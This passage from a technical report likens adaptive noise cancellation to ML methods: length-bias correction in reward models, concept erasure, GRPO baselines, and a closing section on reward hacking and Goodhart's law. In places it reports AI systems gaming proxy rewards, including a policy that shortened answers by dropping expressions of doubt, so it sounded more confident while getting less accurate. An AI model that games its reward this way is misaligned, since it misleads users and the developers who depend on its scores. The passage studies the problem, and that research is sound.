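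Denoising also made medical transcription worse. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) tested only one denoiser, with four modern recognisers, on 500 recordings of mock consultations with and without added noise. Denoising increased the word error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and noise condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points (7.8 on average). It increased errors by 1.3 to 3.2 points even in the original recordings, which probably had too little noise for shrinkage to matter much. The denoiser's developers had trained it to raise predicted listening quality instead of minimising squared error, so the result is weak evidence about shrinkage.

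A denoiser can bring a recording closer to the clean speech and still make it harder to recognise. In *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026) processed 824 noisy English recordings with SAM-Audio, a general sound-separation model. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures closeness to the clean recording, rose from 32.3 to 36.0 dB, but the error rate of a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper rose from 10.5% to 21.7%. Two larger versions had error rates above 100% even before denoising (possible when a recogniser adds many extra words), which suggests a problem with the test setup. Islam and colleagues say their experiments don't establish why recognition got worse.

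The results are different in very heavy noise. Shetu, Habets and Brendel (2026), in *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement*, trained generative networks on about 1,000 hours of very noisy speech. When the noise was 4 to 7 dB stronger than the speech, the networks reduced Whisper's word error rate from 89% to between 39% and 62%, depending on the network. When the noise was at most 3 dB stronger, the rate went from 39% to between 26% and 39%. In still heavier noise, recognition became much worse and the networks added sounds that weren't in the original speech. Denoising therefore seems most useful when a recogniser would otherwise miss most of the words, but the noise hasn't completely hidden them.

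## Removing an unwanted attribute from a reward score or a representation

Developers of chatbots often have to clean up a score instead of a recording. They show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score r. In the usual design, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

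P = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. If the reward model overvalues something, the policy learns to produce more of it.

Reward models often overvalue length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained them on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on a technical question-and-answer site (Stack) and artificial conversations (RLCD). Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Yet the longer answer was the preferred one in only 56%, 60% and 63% of the training pairs.

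Training on the WebGPT scores lengthened the policy's average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the improvement in score remained. They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for approaching a longer target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting answers to the original policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the real reward model.

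The problem has persisted. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between score and length in a standard reward model trained on a more recent dataset.

### Subtracting what length predicts

A common remedy for a reward model's bias towards length is to predict the score from the answer's length alone and subtract that prediction. This is noise cancellation, with the score as the primary input, length as the reference, the answer's quality as the wanted signal and the length bias as the noise. The comparison is this report's own, but the studies described below treat the correction as a problem in regression or causal inference.

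Quality leaks into the reference if better answers tend to be longer, for example because a full explanation takes more words. Suppose that

r = q + βL

L = γq + u

Here q is the answer's quality, L is its length, and u is the part of the length unrelated to quality, such as padding. Both q and u are independent, with a mean of zero and a power of 1. β is the reward model's bias towards length, and γ is how strongly length rises with quality.

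Regressing the score on length gives the weight

E[rL] / E[L²] = β + γ / (1 + γ²)

The correct weight is β, since subtracting βL would leave exactly q. The extra term comes from the leak. Subtracting both leaves

corrected score = (q − γu) / (1 + γ²)

If γ is 1, the corrected score is (q − u)/2. It has lost half of the quality term, and its correlation with quality is only 0.71. It also penalises padding, so the shorter of two equally good answers scores higher.

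In the corrected score, the power of the quality term divided by the power of the rest is 1/γ². This is the reciprocal of the ratio in the length, which contains quality with a power of γ² and padding with a power of 1, so the canceller's formula applies here too. The bias β drops out, just as the primary input did, so even a perfect reward model with no bias would have a correlation of 0.71 after this correction.

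Scores and lengths alone can't show how much of the regression weight is bias. A weight of 0.5 could mean that β is 0.5 and length is unrelated to quality, or that there is no bias and γ is 1. Replacing the straight line with a curve, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does, can capture a more complicated bias, but it still can't show how much of the fit is bias, because the curve can also fit the average quality of answers of each length.

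Subtraction is safe if the true difference in quality between answers of any two given lengths averages zero, as Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) assume in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. The theory in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that the attributes that make an answer good have no effect on the unwanted ones. Both assumptions fail if a good answer needs more words.

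### When the correction should help

One can defend length correction by arguing that the bias is usually much larger than the leak, so removing both still improves the score. As a test of this claim, the table gives the example score's correlation with quality before and after correction.

| γ | Before, β = 0.3 | Before, β = 1 | Before, β = 3 | After, any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
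| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Correcting a positive bias β helps when β exceeds γ/(1 − γ²). When γ is 0.5, β must exceed 0.67. If γ is 1 or more, correction doesn't help however large β is, because length is then at least as much a sign of quality as of padding.

Real reward models also make errors unrelated to length, which weaken the defence of the correction. With γ = 0.5 and β = 1, correction raises the score's correlation with quality from 0.83 to 0.89. If the score also contains an unrelated error with a power of 0.5, correction lowers the correlation from 0.77 to 0.70, because the subtraction shrinks the quality term but leaves the unrelated error at full size. The Westerbork canceller likewise could not remove the primary receiver's own noise. An inaccurate reward model may therefore track quality better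 when length is left in as a crude clue.

The defence therefore holds when length is a poor guide to quality and the reward model is otherwise accurate, but a large bias alone isn't enough.

### Where correction raised accuracy

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence for the defence. They estimated the typical score at each length with a regression that gives most weight to answers of similar length, then subtracted it from each answer's score. They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. Their best version, which also included a fixed penalty for length, raised the benchmark score by an average of 3.11 points. Four models got worse, by about a point at most. Models with a stronger bias gained more, as the formula predicts if length is a poor guide to the better answer there.

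They also trained policies on the corrected scores. Compared with training on the original scores, this raised win rates against a baseline by about 9.5 points for a Llama model and 7 for a Gemma model. But the win rates were also corrected for length, so this test shares some of the method's assumptions.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected AlpacaEval's rankings for answer length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval ranks language models by asking GPT-4 to compare their answers with a baseline model's on 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with separate terms for the model's ability, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Before the correction, telling the baseline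 model to be concise or wordy moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, and after it the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the leak. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The bad answers were now all short, so the regression attributed their losses to length and added the wins it predicted for full-length answers. The win rate was 3.7% without correction and 25.9% with it. Penalizing the size of the length weight reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% and hardly affected entries that hadn't been manipulated. Limiting a canceller's weights works in the same way.

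### Where correction lowered accuracy

Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the training data by discarding comparisons until the preferred answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. They also tried random pairing, which adds examples where an answer to the question asked is preferred to an answer to a different question. The table gives accuracy on held-out preferences, with the correlation between score and length in brackets.

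| Data | Standard | Balanced | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% (0.72) | 52.6% (−0.13) | 62.5% (0.35) |
| Stack | 70% (0.55) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 72.6% (0.37) |
| RLCD | 80% (0.67) | 73.1% (0.62) | 80% (0.43) |

Balancing lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Leakage can't account for the whole drop, because balancing also leaves less data to learn from, and on RLCD, accuracy fell even though the correlation with length barely changed. Random pairing reduced the correlation without lowering accuracy. This method trains the reward model to use relevance, another sign of quality, and doesn't subtract anything.

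In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality. The training penalised any correlation between the quality output and length, and the policy learned only from the quality output. The quality output's correlation with length was −0.03, and overall accuracy on human preferences fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where people had preferred the longer answer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they had preferred the shorter one.

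These figures suggest that ODIN removed less of the length bias than its near-zero correlation with length implies. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The figures imply that the standard model favoured the longer answer in about 78% of pairs, and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN's training calculated the correlation across answers to many different questions, and a score can be uncorrelated with length across questions but still favour the longer of two answers to the same question.

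Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested both methods on WebGPT and found that balancing lowered accuracy by about 3 points and ODIN by about 4. They argue that some questions call for long answers and others for short ones, so a uniform correction removes a legitimate preference along with the bias. They classed the test pairs as "length-sensitive" or "length-neutral" by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers.

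| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors, length-sensitive pairs | Errors, length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% |

If the length-sensitive pairs are those in which people chose the longer answer, then ODIN went from favouring the longer answer in nearly three quarters of pairs to just under half. That is a much bigger change than in its original test, and accuracy also fell further. Some shift between the two columns of errors is inevitable, because any model that relies less on length will do worse when the longer answer is the right one. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that the correction removed something useful.

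Bu and colleagues' adaptive method separates the score into a quality part and a length part, then adds some of the length part back, depending on the question. It was slightly more accurate than the standard model. The method requires information about when length matters, which the regression on length alone can't provide.

Accuracy on human preferences is an imperfect measure here because people may favour long answers regardless of quality, so a drop in accuracy could partly be an improvement. Tests of the trained policies don't resolve this. In Bu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o preferred the ODIN-trained policy in 28% of comparisons and the standard one in 31%, with the rest ties. The adaptive method won 37% and lost 28%. But GPT-4o may also prefer longer answers. Chen and colleagues asked eight students to compare policies whose answers had similar average lengths, and the students preferred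 those trained with ODIN.

Some tests have the opposite weakness and can reward overcorrection. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from human votes where people preferred the shorter or less formatted answer. A score that always favoured the shorter, plainer answer would do very well on it. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the training comparisons in *Patterning in Practice* and gained 14.2 points on a set of pairs where style points towards the wrong answer. Accuracy on the whole benchmark stayed about the same, so the gain came with losses on other pairs. They traced a decline on some safety questions to a small group of training comparisons.

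### A correction that works only on average

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-tested Huang and colleagues' method on five reward models. Across all answers in AlpacaEval, the method nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length, cutting its average size from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four most advanced models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one model.

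A canceller can fail in a similar way when the reference contains little speech overall but a lot at some frequencies. A policy chooses between answers to one question at a time, so the correlation within each question is the one that matters.

Lamparth and colleagues say overcorrection can result from removing "a genuinely informative component" of an attribute, which is the same fault as leakage. They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because training moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the test. They surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had worked without side effects, although better policies were reported for twelve.

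Their own experiment shows a side effect that a simple canceller can't have, because a recording doesn't change in response to the filter. They trained a small Llama model with a fixed penalty for length. The average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Expressions of doubt take up words, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers without them, so cutting them was an easy way for the policy to shorten its answers.

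### Changing the length and keeping the content

In the worked example, the right weight is β, which is how much the score rises when padding alone makes an answer longer. Developers can measure β by writing long and short versions of the same answer. If both versions have the same quality, the difference in length contains only u, so the reference contains none of the desired signal.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 and a wordy version of the correct one of about 477. An older reward model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, had the opposite fault and were less likely to choose the correct answer over the incorrect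 one when the correct answer was wordy. The formula predicts this for an overcorrected score, which penalises padding.

Fein and colleagues then averaged the difference in the reward model's internal activity between the wordy answers and the short ones. This gave them a direction in the model's representation, and they removed each answer's component along it before the final layer calculated the score. The correction reduced the bias in both the older and the newer models without lowering accuracy on the short answers, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method on five reward models, it improved results for four but worsened them in at least one setting for the fifth.

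*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) applies the same idea to the training data, using some pairs with similar content but different lengths and others with similar lengths but different content. It reports less length bias and more concise policies. Both methods depend on the rewriting, because if the wordy version is also harder to follow, the comparison again mixes quality with length.

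### Erasing a concept from a network's representation

Fein and colleagues' correction is an example of concept erasure. A neural network represents a piece of text as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and its later layers use this representation to produce the output. Developers may want to remove an attribute from the representation. For example, they may not want a program that predicts people's professions from their biographies to use gender.

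Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula for this. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the representation better than it could by ignoring the representation altogether. Among all linear edits with this guarantee, LEACE changes the representation least. If the attribute z is known for every text, the edited representation is

x′ = x − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁻¹ (z − E[z])

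where Σ_xz contains the covariances of the representation x with the attribute, and Σ_zz those of the attribute with itself. Belrose and colleagues point out that this is what remains after an ordinary least-squares regression of x on z, apart from a constant. In canceller terms, it is the Wiener solution with the attribute as the reference and each number in the representation as a primary input. For an attribute with two values, it shifts the two groups of texts until their averages coincide.

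The guarantee covers only the attribute. Suppose that a dataset contains two professions, nurse and engineer, in equal numbers, and that 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the engineers are men. Code profession as y = 1 or −1 and gender as z = 1 or −1, so that the two usually match. Their correlation is 0.8. If one number in the representation records only the profession, the formula changes it from y to

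y − 0.8z

The number shrinks from 1 to 0.2 in size for the 90% of people whose gender is typical of their profession, and grows to 1.8 for the other 10%. The profession can still be read from it, but for most people a much smaller error could now hide it. ODIN's accuracy similarly fell on the common kind of pair and rose on the less common kind.

The edited number has a correlation of 0.6 with profession. In general, the correlation with the wanted signal after editing is √(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between the wanted signal and the attribute. The same formula gives the 0.71 in the length example. A modest c therefore does little harm. At c = 0.2, the correlation with the wanted signal is still 0.98.

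The attribute usually isn't known when the network is in use, so LEACE has to find it in the representation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for an attribute with two values, LEACE rescales the representation and then removes at most one direction. Any other feature that lies partly along that direction loses that part.

### What else disappears with the concept

Earlier erasure methods trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept, then removed whatever the probe used. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed why this can damage features that the main task needs. A probe uses any feature that helps it predict the concept, including features merely correlated with the concept. Even in a setup designed to make the concept as easy as possible to isolate, the probe put some weight on other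 features.

LEACE avoids part of this criticism because it doesn't depend on how well a probe is trained, and it changes the representation no more than necessary. But it must remove all covariance with the concept, including covariance that comes from the main task, as the professions example shows.

The damage varies from layer to layer. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase negation from BERT, an older language model, and tested the model on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Erasing negation at the sixth of its 12 layers lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7%, as one would expect, since the word "not" often decides the answer. But the same edit slightly improved performance on average across the deeper layers, apparently because it also removed some misleading similarities between sentences.

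Erasing a concept from an image generator can cause similar damage to related concepts, although the methods differ in that they alter the generator itself. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) tested how often a recognition program could identify the requested object after developers had erased "cat". The most thorough method cut the rate from 100% to 5% for cats, from 100% to 27% for tigers and from 94% to 12% for lynxes, but left it at 100% for houses. A gentler method left cats at 14% and tigers at 94%.

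*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) proposes an edit that has the same guarantee as LEACE and also keeps the representation's covariance with the main task's label unchanged. The method tended to preserve accuracy better when the task and the concept were strongly correlated, including on a set of biographies. It doesn't guarantee good performance on the task, and the example suggests why. Multiplying y − 0.8z by 2.8 would restore its original covariance with profession, but would also multiply any error in it by 2.8. The rescaling may help if the network's later layers depend on a signal of the original size, but it adds no information about profession.

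*Erasing the Wrong Thing* also considers a weaker requirement, which applies separately within each category of the main task. In the example, the representation would only have to hide gender among nurses and among engineers. A number that records only the profession already does this, so it would need no change. Three-quarter sibling regression protects the seasonal pattern in the moth counts in the same way. Under this requirement, though, anyone who can read the profession from the representation could still guess a person's gender correctly 90% of the time. To prevent that as well, the developer would have to remove some of the information about profession.

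## Reward baselines that subtract part of the learning signal

After a reward model or answer-checking program scores an answer, reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the score the policy typically gets on that question. This reduces noise in training, but a badly chosen baseline also removes part of what the policy should learn.

### Why subtracting a baseline is normally safe

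In policy-gradient training, the policy picks an answer y with probability π(y) and receives a reward R. The training program then changes the policy's weights in proportion to

(R − b) ∇log π(y)

Here b is the baseline, and ∇log π(y) is the direction of parameter change that makes the answer y more likely. The update makes an answer more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below.

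Suppose the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of answering a question correctly, and currently answers correctly half the time. Then ∇log π is 0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. If the right answer earns a reward of 101 and the wrong one earns 100, training without a baseline produces updates of 50.5 and −50. These average 0.25, but estimating that average accurately would take a great many answers. With a baseline of 100.5, both updates are exactly 0.25.

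The average stays the same for any baseline that ignores the answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the standard proof. Since π(y)∇log π(y) = ∇π(y), the baseline's average contribution is

Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y)

= b ∇(Σ π(y)) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total can't change. The proof takes b outside the sum, which is allowed only if b is the same for every answer. This condition corresponds to the canceller's requirement that its reference contain none of the desired signal.

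### Comparing an answer with its own group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning models, has the policy answer each question G times and uses the mean reward of those answers as the baseline. That mean includes the reward of the answer being judged, so GRPO subtracts part of each reward from itself.

The loss is easy to calculate. If bᵢ is the mean reward of the other G − 1 answers, the group mean is (Rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ)/G, and therefore

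Rᵢ − mean = ((G − 1)/G) (Rᵢ − bᵢ)

With eight answers, every update is 12.5% smaller than it would be if the baseline left out the answer being judged. If two of the eight are right and earn a reward of 1, the group mean is 0.25, so each right answer gets 0.75 after the baseline is subtracted. If the baseline were the mean of the other seven answers, which is 1/7, each right answer would get 0.857.

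This loss is harmless because it shrinks every update by the same factor, and a slightly larger learning rate (the training step size) makes up for it. The factor would matter only if the group size varied, because questions with small groups would then count for less.

The leave-one-out baseline (RLOO) avoids this loss of signal by using bᵢ itself. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to language-model training and reports that it consistently outperformed PPO, a more complicated method with a learned baseline. That result is weak evidence about the effect of self-subtraction, because PPO's baseline differs in other ways.

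### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The original GRPO also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the self-subtraction has no effect. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) proves that leave-one-out differences give the same result when divided by their own standard deviation, because the differences and their standard deviation are larger by the same factor.

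Dividing by the standard deviation does change what the policy learns. When rewards are 1 or 0 and k of the G answers are right, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the size of a question's update equals the standard deviation with the division and its square without it. The table gives the sizes for groups of eight.

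| Right answers | Without dividing | After dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

A question with one right answer has 44% of the influence of an evenly split one without the division, and 66% with it. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because very hard and very easy questions gain weight. With large groups, the division makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average of p, where p is the policy's success rate on a question. This function rises most steeply near 0 and 1. For a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that the division raises extremely easy or hard problems' share of the learning signal from 13.9% to 24.7%.

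Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation, along with a second division that penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. In their test on a small model, wrong answers became much shorter without a notable loss of accuracy. Because they made both changes together, the test doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

It isn't clear that the difficulty bias does harm. Ge and Liang prove in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) that, under mild conditions, the division speeds up learning by adapting the size of each step. With 7-billion-parameter models, they found no statistically significant difference between results with and without it.

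*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) claims a bias separate from the division and self-subtraction. It considers only groups that contain both right and wrong answers, since the others produce no update. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, a mixed group of eight has a mean reward of at least 0.125, so a right answer gets an advantage of at most 0.875 instead of 0.95. Across all groups, the mean is still correct on average.

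### When the other answers' rewards carry the signal

Leaving an answer's own reward out of the baseline protects the signal only if the other rewards don't depend on that answer. Some developers break this condition on purpose, for instance by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group, to keep the policy from always producing the same answer.

Suppose the policy gives two answers of quality q₁ and q₂, and each earns a bonus B for how different they are. Then

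R₁ − R₂ = (q₁ + B) − (q₂ + B) = q₁ − q₂

The bonus cancels out, however large the developer makes it. This is leakage in the strict sense, because the reference (here, the baseline) contains the same wanted signal as the reward.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out the general case. For a bonus based on pairs of answers, the update keeps a fraction

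(G − 2) / (2(G − 1))

of the bonus's proper weight, which is 0 for two answers, 1/3 for four and 3/7 for eight. The baseline isn't responsible for the whole loss. Even without one, the update would keep only half, since it rewards an answer for its own bonus but not for raising the bonuses of the others. The baseline then removes 1/(G − 1) of that half. Leave-one-out baselines do no better, because they differ from the group mean only by a constant factor.

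Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions with the same spread of opinions as people in a given country. The reward favoured popular answers and penalised repeating another answer in the group. With two answers per question, the penalty cancels and only popularity is left, so the theory predicts that the model will always give the majority answer. After training, at least 90% of the model's answers were the same on 97% of the test items. Its squared error against the real distribution rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 after. Training without a group baseline gave an error of 0.13.

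Their correction credits each answer with what it adds to the whole group's reward and uses a baseline calculated without that answer. This reduced the error to 0.08. A separate test of open-ended writing also used two answers per question in training. The number of distinct answers among ten fell from 4.33 to 2.65 with GRPO and rose to 4.56 with the correction. Larger groups helped GRPO, but it still did worse than the correction.

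### A baseline that predicts the reward from the answer

The loss can be total if the baseline comes from a model that sees the answer. Suppose a developer trains the model to minimise the average of (R − b)², as developers normally do with learned baselines. Its best prediction is

b(y) = E[R | y]

If the answer fully determines the reward, as when a program checks a sum, this prediction equals the reward, so R − b is zero for every answer and the policy learns nothing. If the reward also depends on chance, R − b contains only the random part. The policy's weights then change at random and don't improve on average.

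The baseline model scores perfectly on its own measure, and the updates have as little variance as possible, which was the reason for having a baseline. A canceller with a badly contaminated reference likewise reaches its lowest output power by removing the speech.

There is a way to use such a baseline without losing the signal. When b depends on the answer, the average amount it removes from the update is

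Σ π(y) b(y) ∇log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) b(y) = ∇E[b(y)]

The developer can calculate this amount and add it back:

(R − b(y)) ∇log π(y) + ∇E[b(y)]

This update is correct on average for any b. In the example of the policy that is right half the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, a perfect baseline makes the first term zero, so the correction term supplies the entire learning signal. The average of b is then the probability of a right answer, and the slope of that probability is 0.25, which is the correct update.

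When there are only a few possible actions, a computer can add up the terms of the correction directly. A language model has too many possible long answers to do this. For robots, whose movements vary continuously, researchers either estimate the correction or choose a baseline simple enough that they can calculate the correction exactly.

### Retesting the claimed gains

Several papers reported that baselines of this kind, with the correction, made learning much faster. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) checked these claims on simulated robots.

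"The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning" divides the noise in the updates into three sources: the situations the robot meets, the action it chooses, and chance events afterwards. Letting the baseline see the action can reduce only the noise from the choice of action, and an ordinary baseline already removes much of that. In the paper's experiments, the remainder was often small compared with the noise from later events. Where a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, the ones that could be trained in practice were no better than ordinary baselines.

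They then examined the code behind three published methods and found that it departed from the papers' equations:

- In Q-Prop, the code rescaled the main term but not the correction, so the two no longer matched. With both rescaled, Q-Prop did about as well as a standard method without it. The mismatched version did better than both on two simulated robots.
- The code for Stein control variates fitted the baseline to a batch of data and then used it on the same batch. The paper had reported that noise fell by up to a factor of a million compared with an ordinary baseline, but this came from a poorly trained value function (a model that predicts future reward from the situation). Adding an ordinary baseline reduced the noise about as much.
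- The robot experiments with LAX had programming errors, and once Tucker and colleagues corrected them, the method showed no advantage over an ordinary baseline.

Q-Prop's gains were real, but they came from a biased update. A slightly biased update with much less noise can speed up learning, but its results are less predictable. The biased Stein method did best on a simulated humanoid and was unstable on another robot.

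Fitting a baseline on the same batch it is applied to is dangerous, even if the baseline never sees the action. With one answer per question, a large enough network can memorise the reward each question received, and R − b is again zero. Tucker and colleagues warn that a powerful model can eliminate the learning signal this way. The network's weights carry information about the answer, just as PAPER-64's weighting carried information about the data it cleaned, because it was calculated from those data.

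### Giving the baseline more information safely

In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained baselines to predict, after each token, the reward a language model's answer will receive. Such a baseline may use the tokens so far, the correct solution, and the policy's other answers and their rewards. It must not use the token it is used to evaluate, anything the policy generates later in that answer, or the reward the answer receives.

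Across four experiments with 4-billion-parameter models, baselines with this extra information did better than both ordinary learned baselines and group means. The gain over ordinary learned baselines was largest for Sudoku, where the baseline had access to the solved grid. Venkatraman and colleagues also tried mixing a learned baseline with the leave-one-out mean. They set the proportions from earlier batches only, because fitting them to the current rewards would have made each baseline depend on the reward it was subtracted from.

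### Comparison with the noise canceller

| Noise canceller | Policy-gradient training |
|---|---|
| Primary input, d | Reward, R |
| Wanted signal, s | How much better or worse the answer does than the policy's average on that question |
| Noise, n | That average, plus luck |
| Reference input, x | The information used to calculate the baseline |
| Noise estimate, y | Baseline, b |
| Output, e = d − y | R − b |
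| Clean reference | A baseline that doesn't depend on the answer |

A learned baseline matches an adaptive noise canceller exactly, up to and including the subtraction. Both minimise the average squared remainder, the best solution for both is the conditional mean, and both remove whatever part of the wanted signal their inputs can predict.

GRPO's self-subtraction also fits the one-weight canceller, in which the speech gain is 1 − aw. Here the leak a is 1/G and the weight w is 1, so the gain is 1 − 1/G. Training the weight made the signal loss worse for the pilot's speech, but it wouldn't do so here. All the answers to a question come from the same policy, so the best prediction of any one reward from the group mean is the mean itself, which keeps the weight at 1. The remedy is to scale up the result, which is equivalent to turning up the volume.

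A canceller sends the remainder to the listener, including any noise the filter missed, whereas policy-gradient training multiplies it by ∇log π(y) and averages over many answers. A poor baseline therefore slows learning but doesn't change the average direction of the updates, as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the answer.

The developer also knows the policy's probabilities exactly, and can use them to calculate what a contaminated baseline removes and add it back. An engineer would need a separate copy of the pilot's voice to restore it in the same way. But the developer's correction restores only the update that R would have produced, so if R is a flawed proxy reward, the policy still learns R's flaws.

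## Where the comparison with proxy rewards holds and where it fails

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in its reward. For example, a boat in a racing game learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. With both the boat and the leaking canceller, the measured quantity improves while what the designers care about gets worse.

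### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_proxy(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns, and J_true(π) its average under the reward the designers really have in mind. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

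Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the result worse. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

In their example, a robot's owner wants a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen, and values the three rooms equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but it can never raise its score by cleaning fewer rooms.

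Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable proxies are rare. If policies may choose actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant.

A noise canceller fits this definition if each filter setting counts as a policy and lower output power counts as a higher score. When the reference contains none of the desired signal, output power and residual noise power differ by a constant, so they rank every setting identically and the proxy is unhackable. The proxy becomes hackable if the desired signal leaks into the reference. Because the definition applies to a pair of rewards in a particular environment, the same objective can be safe in one cockpit but unsafe in another where the signal leaks.

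### The kinds of Goodhart's law

Reward hacking is often described as an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

- In the regressional kind, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. If goal and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an option that scores 2 above average is on average only 1 above average in truth. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
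- In the extremal kind, optimisation leads to conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the measure. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- In the causal kind, someone changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' grades.
- In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

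*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to deal with, because a statistician can estimate how much of a high score is probably luck and correct for it. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because it appears only once the system is in unfamiliar conditions.

### The case for the comparison

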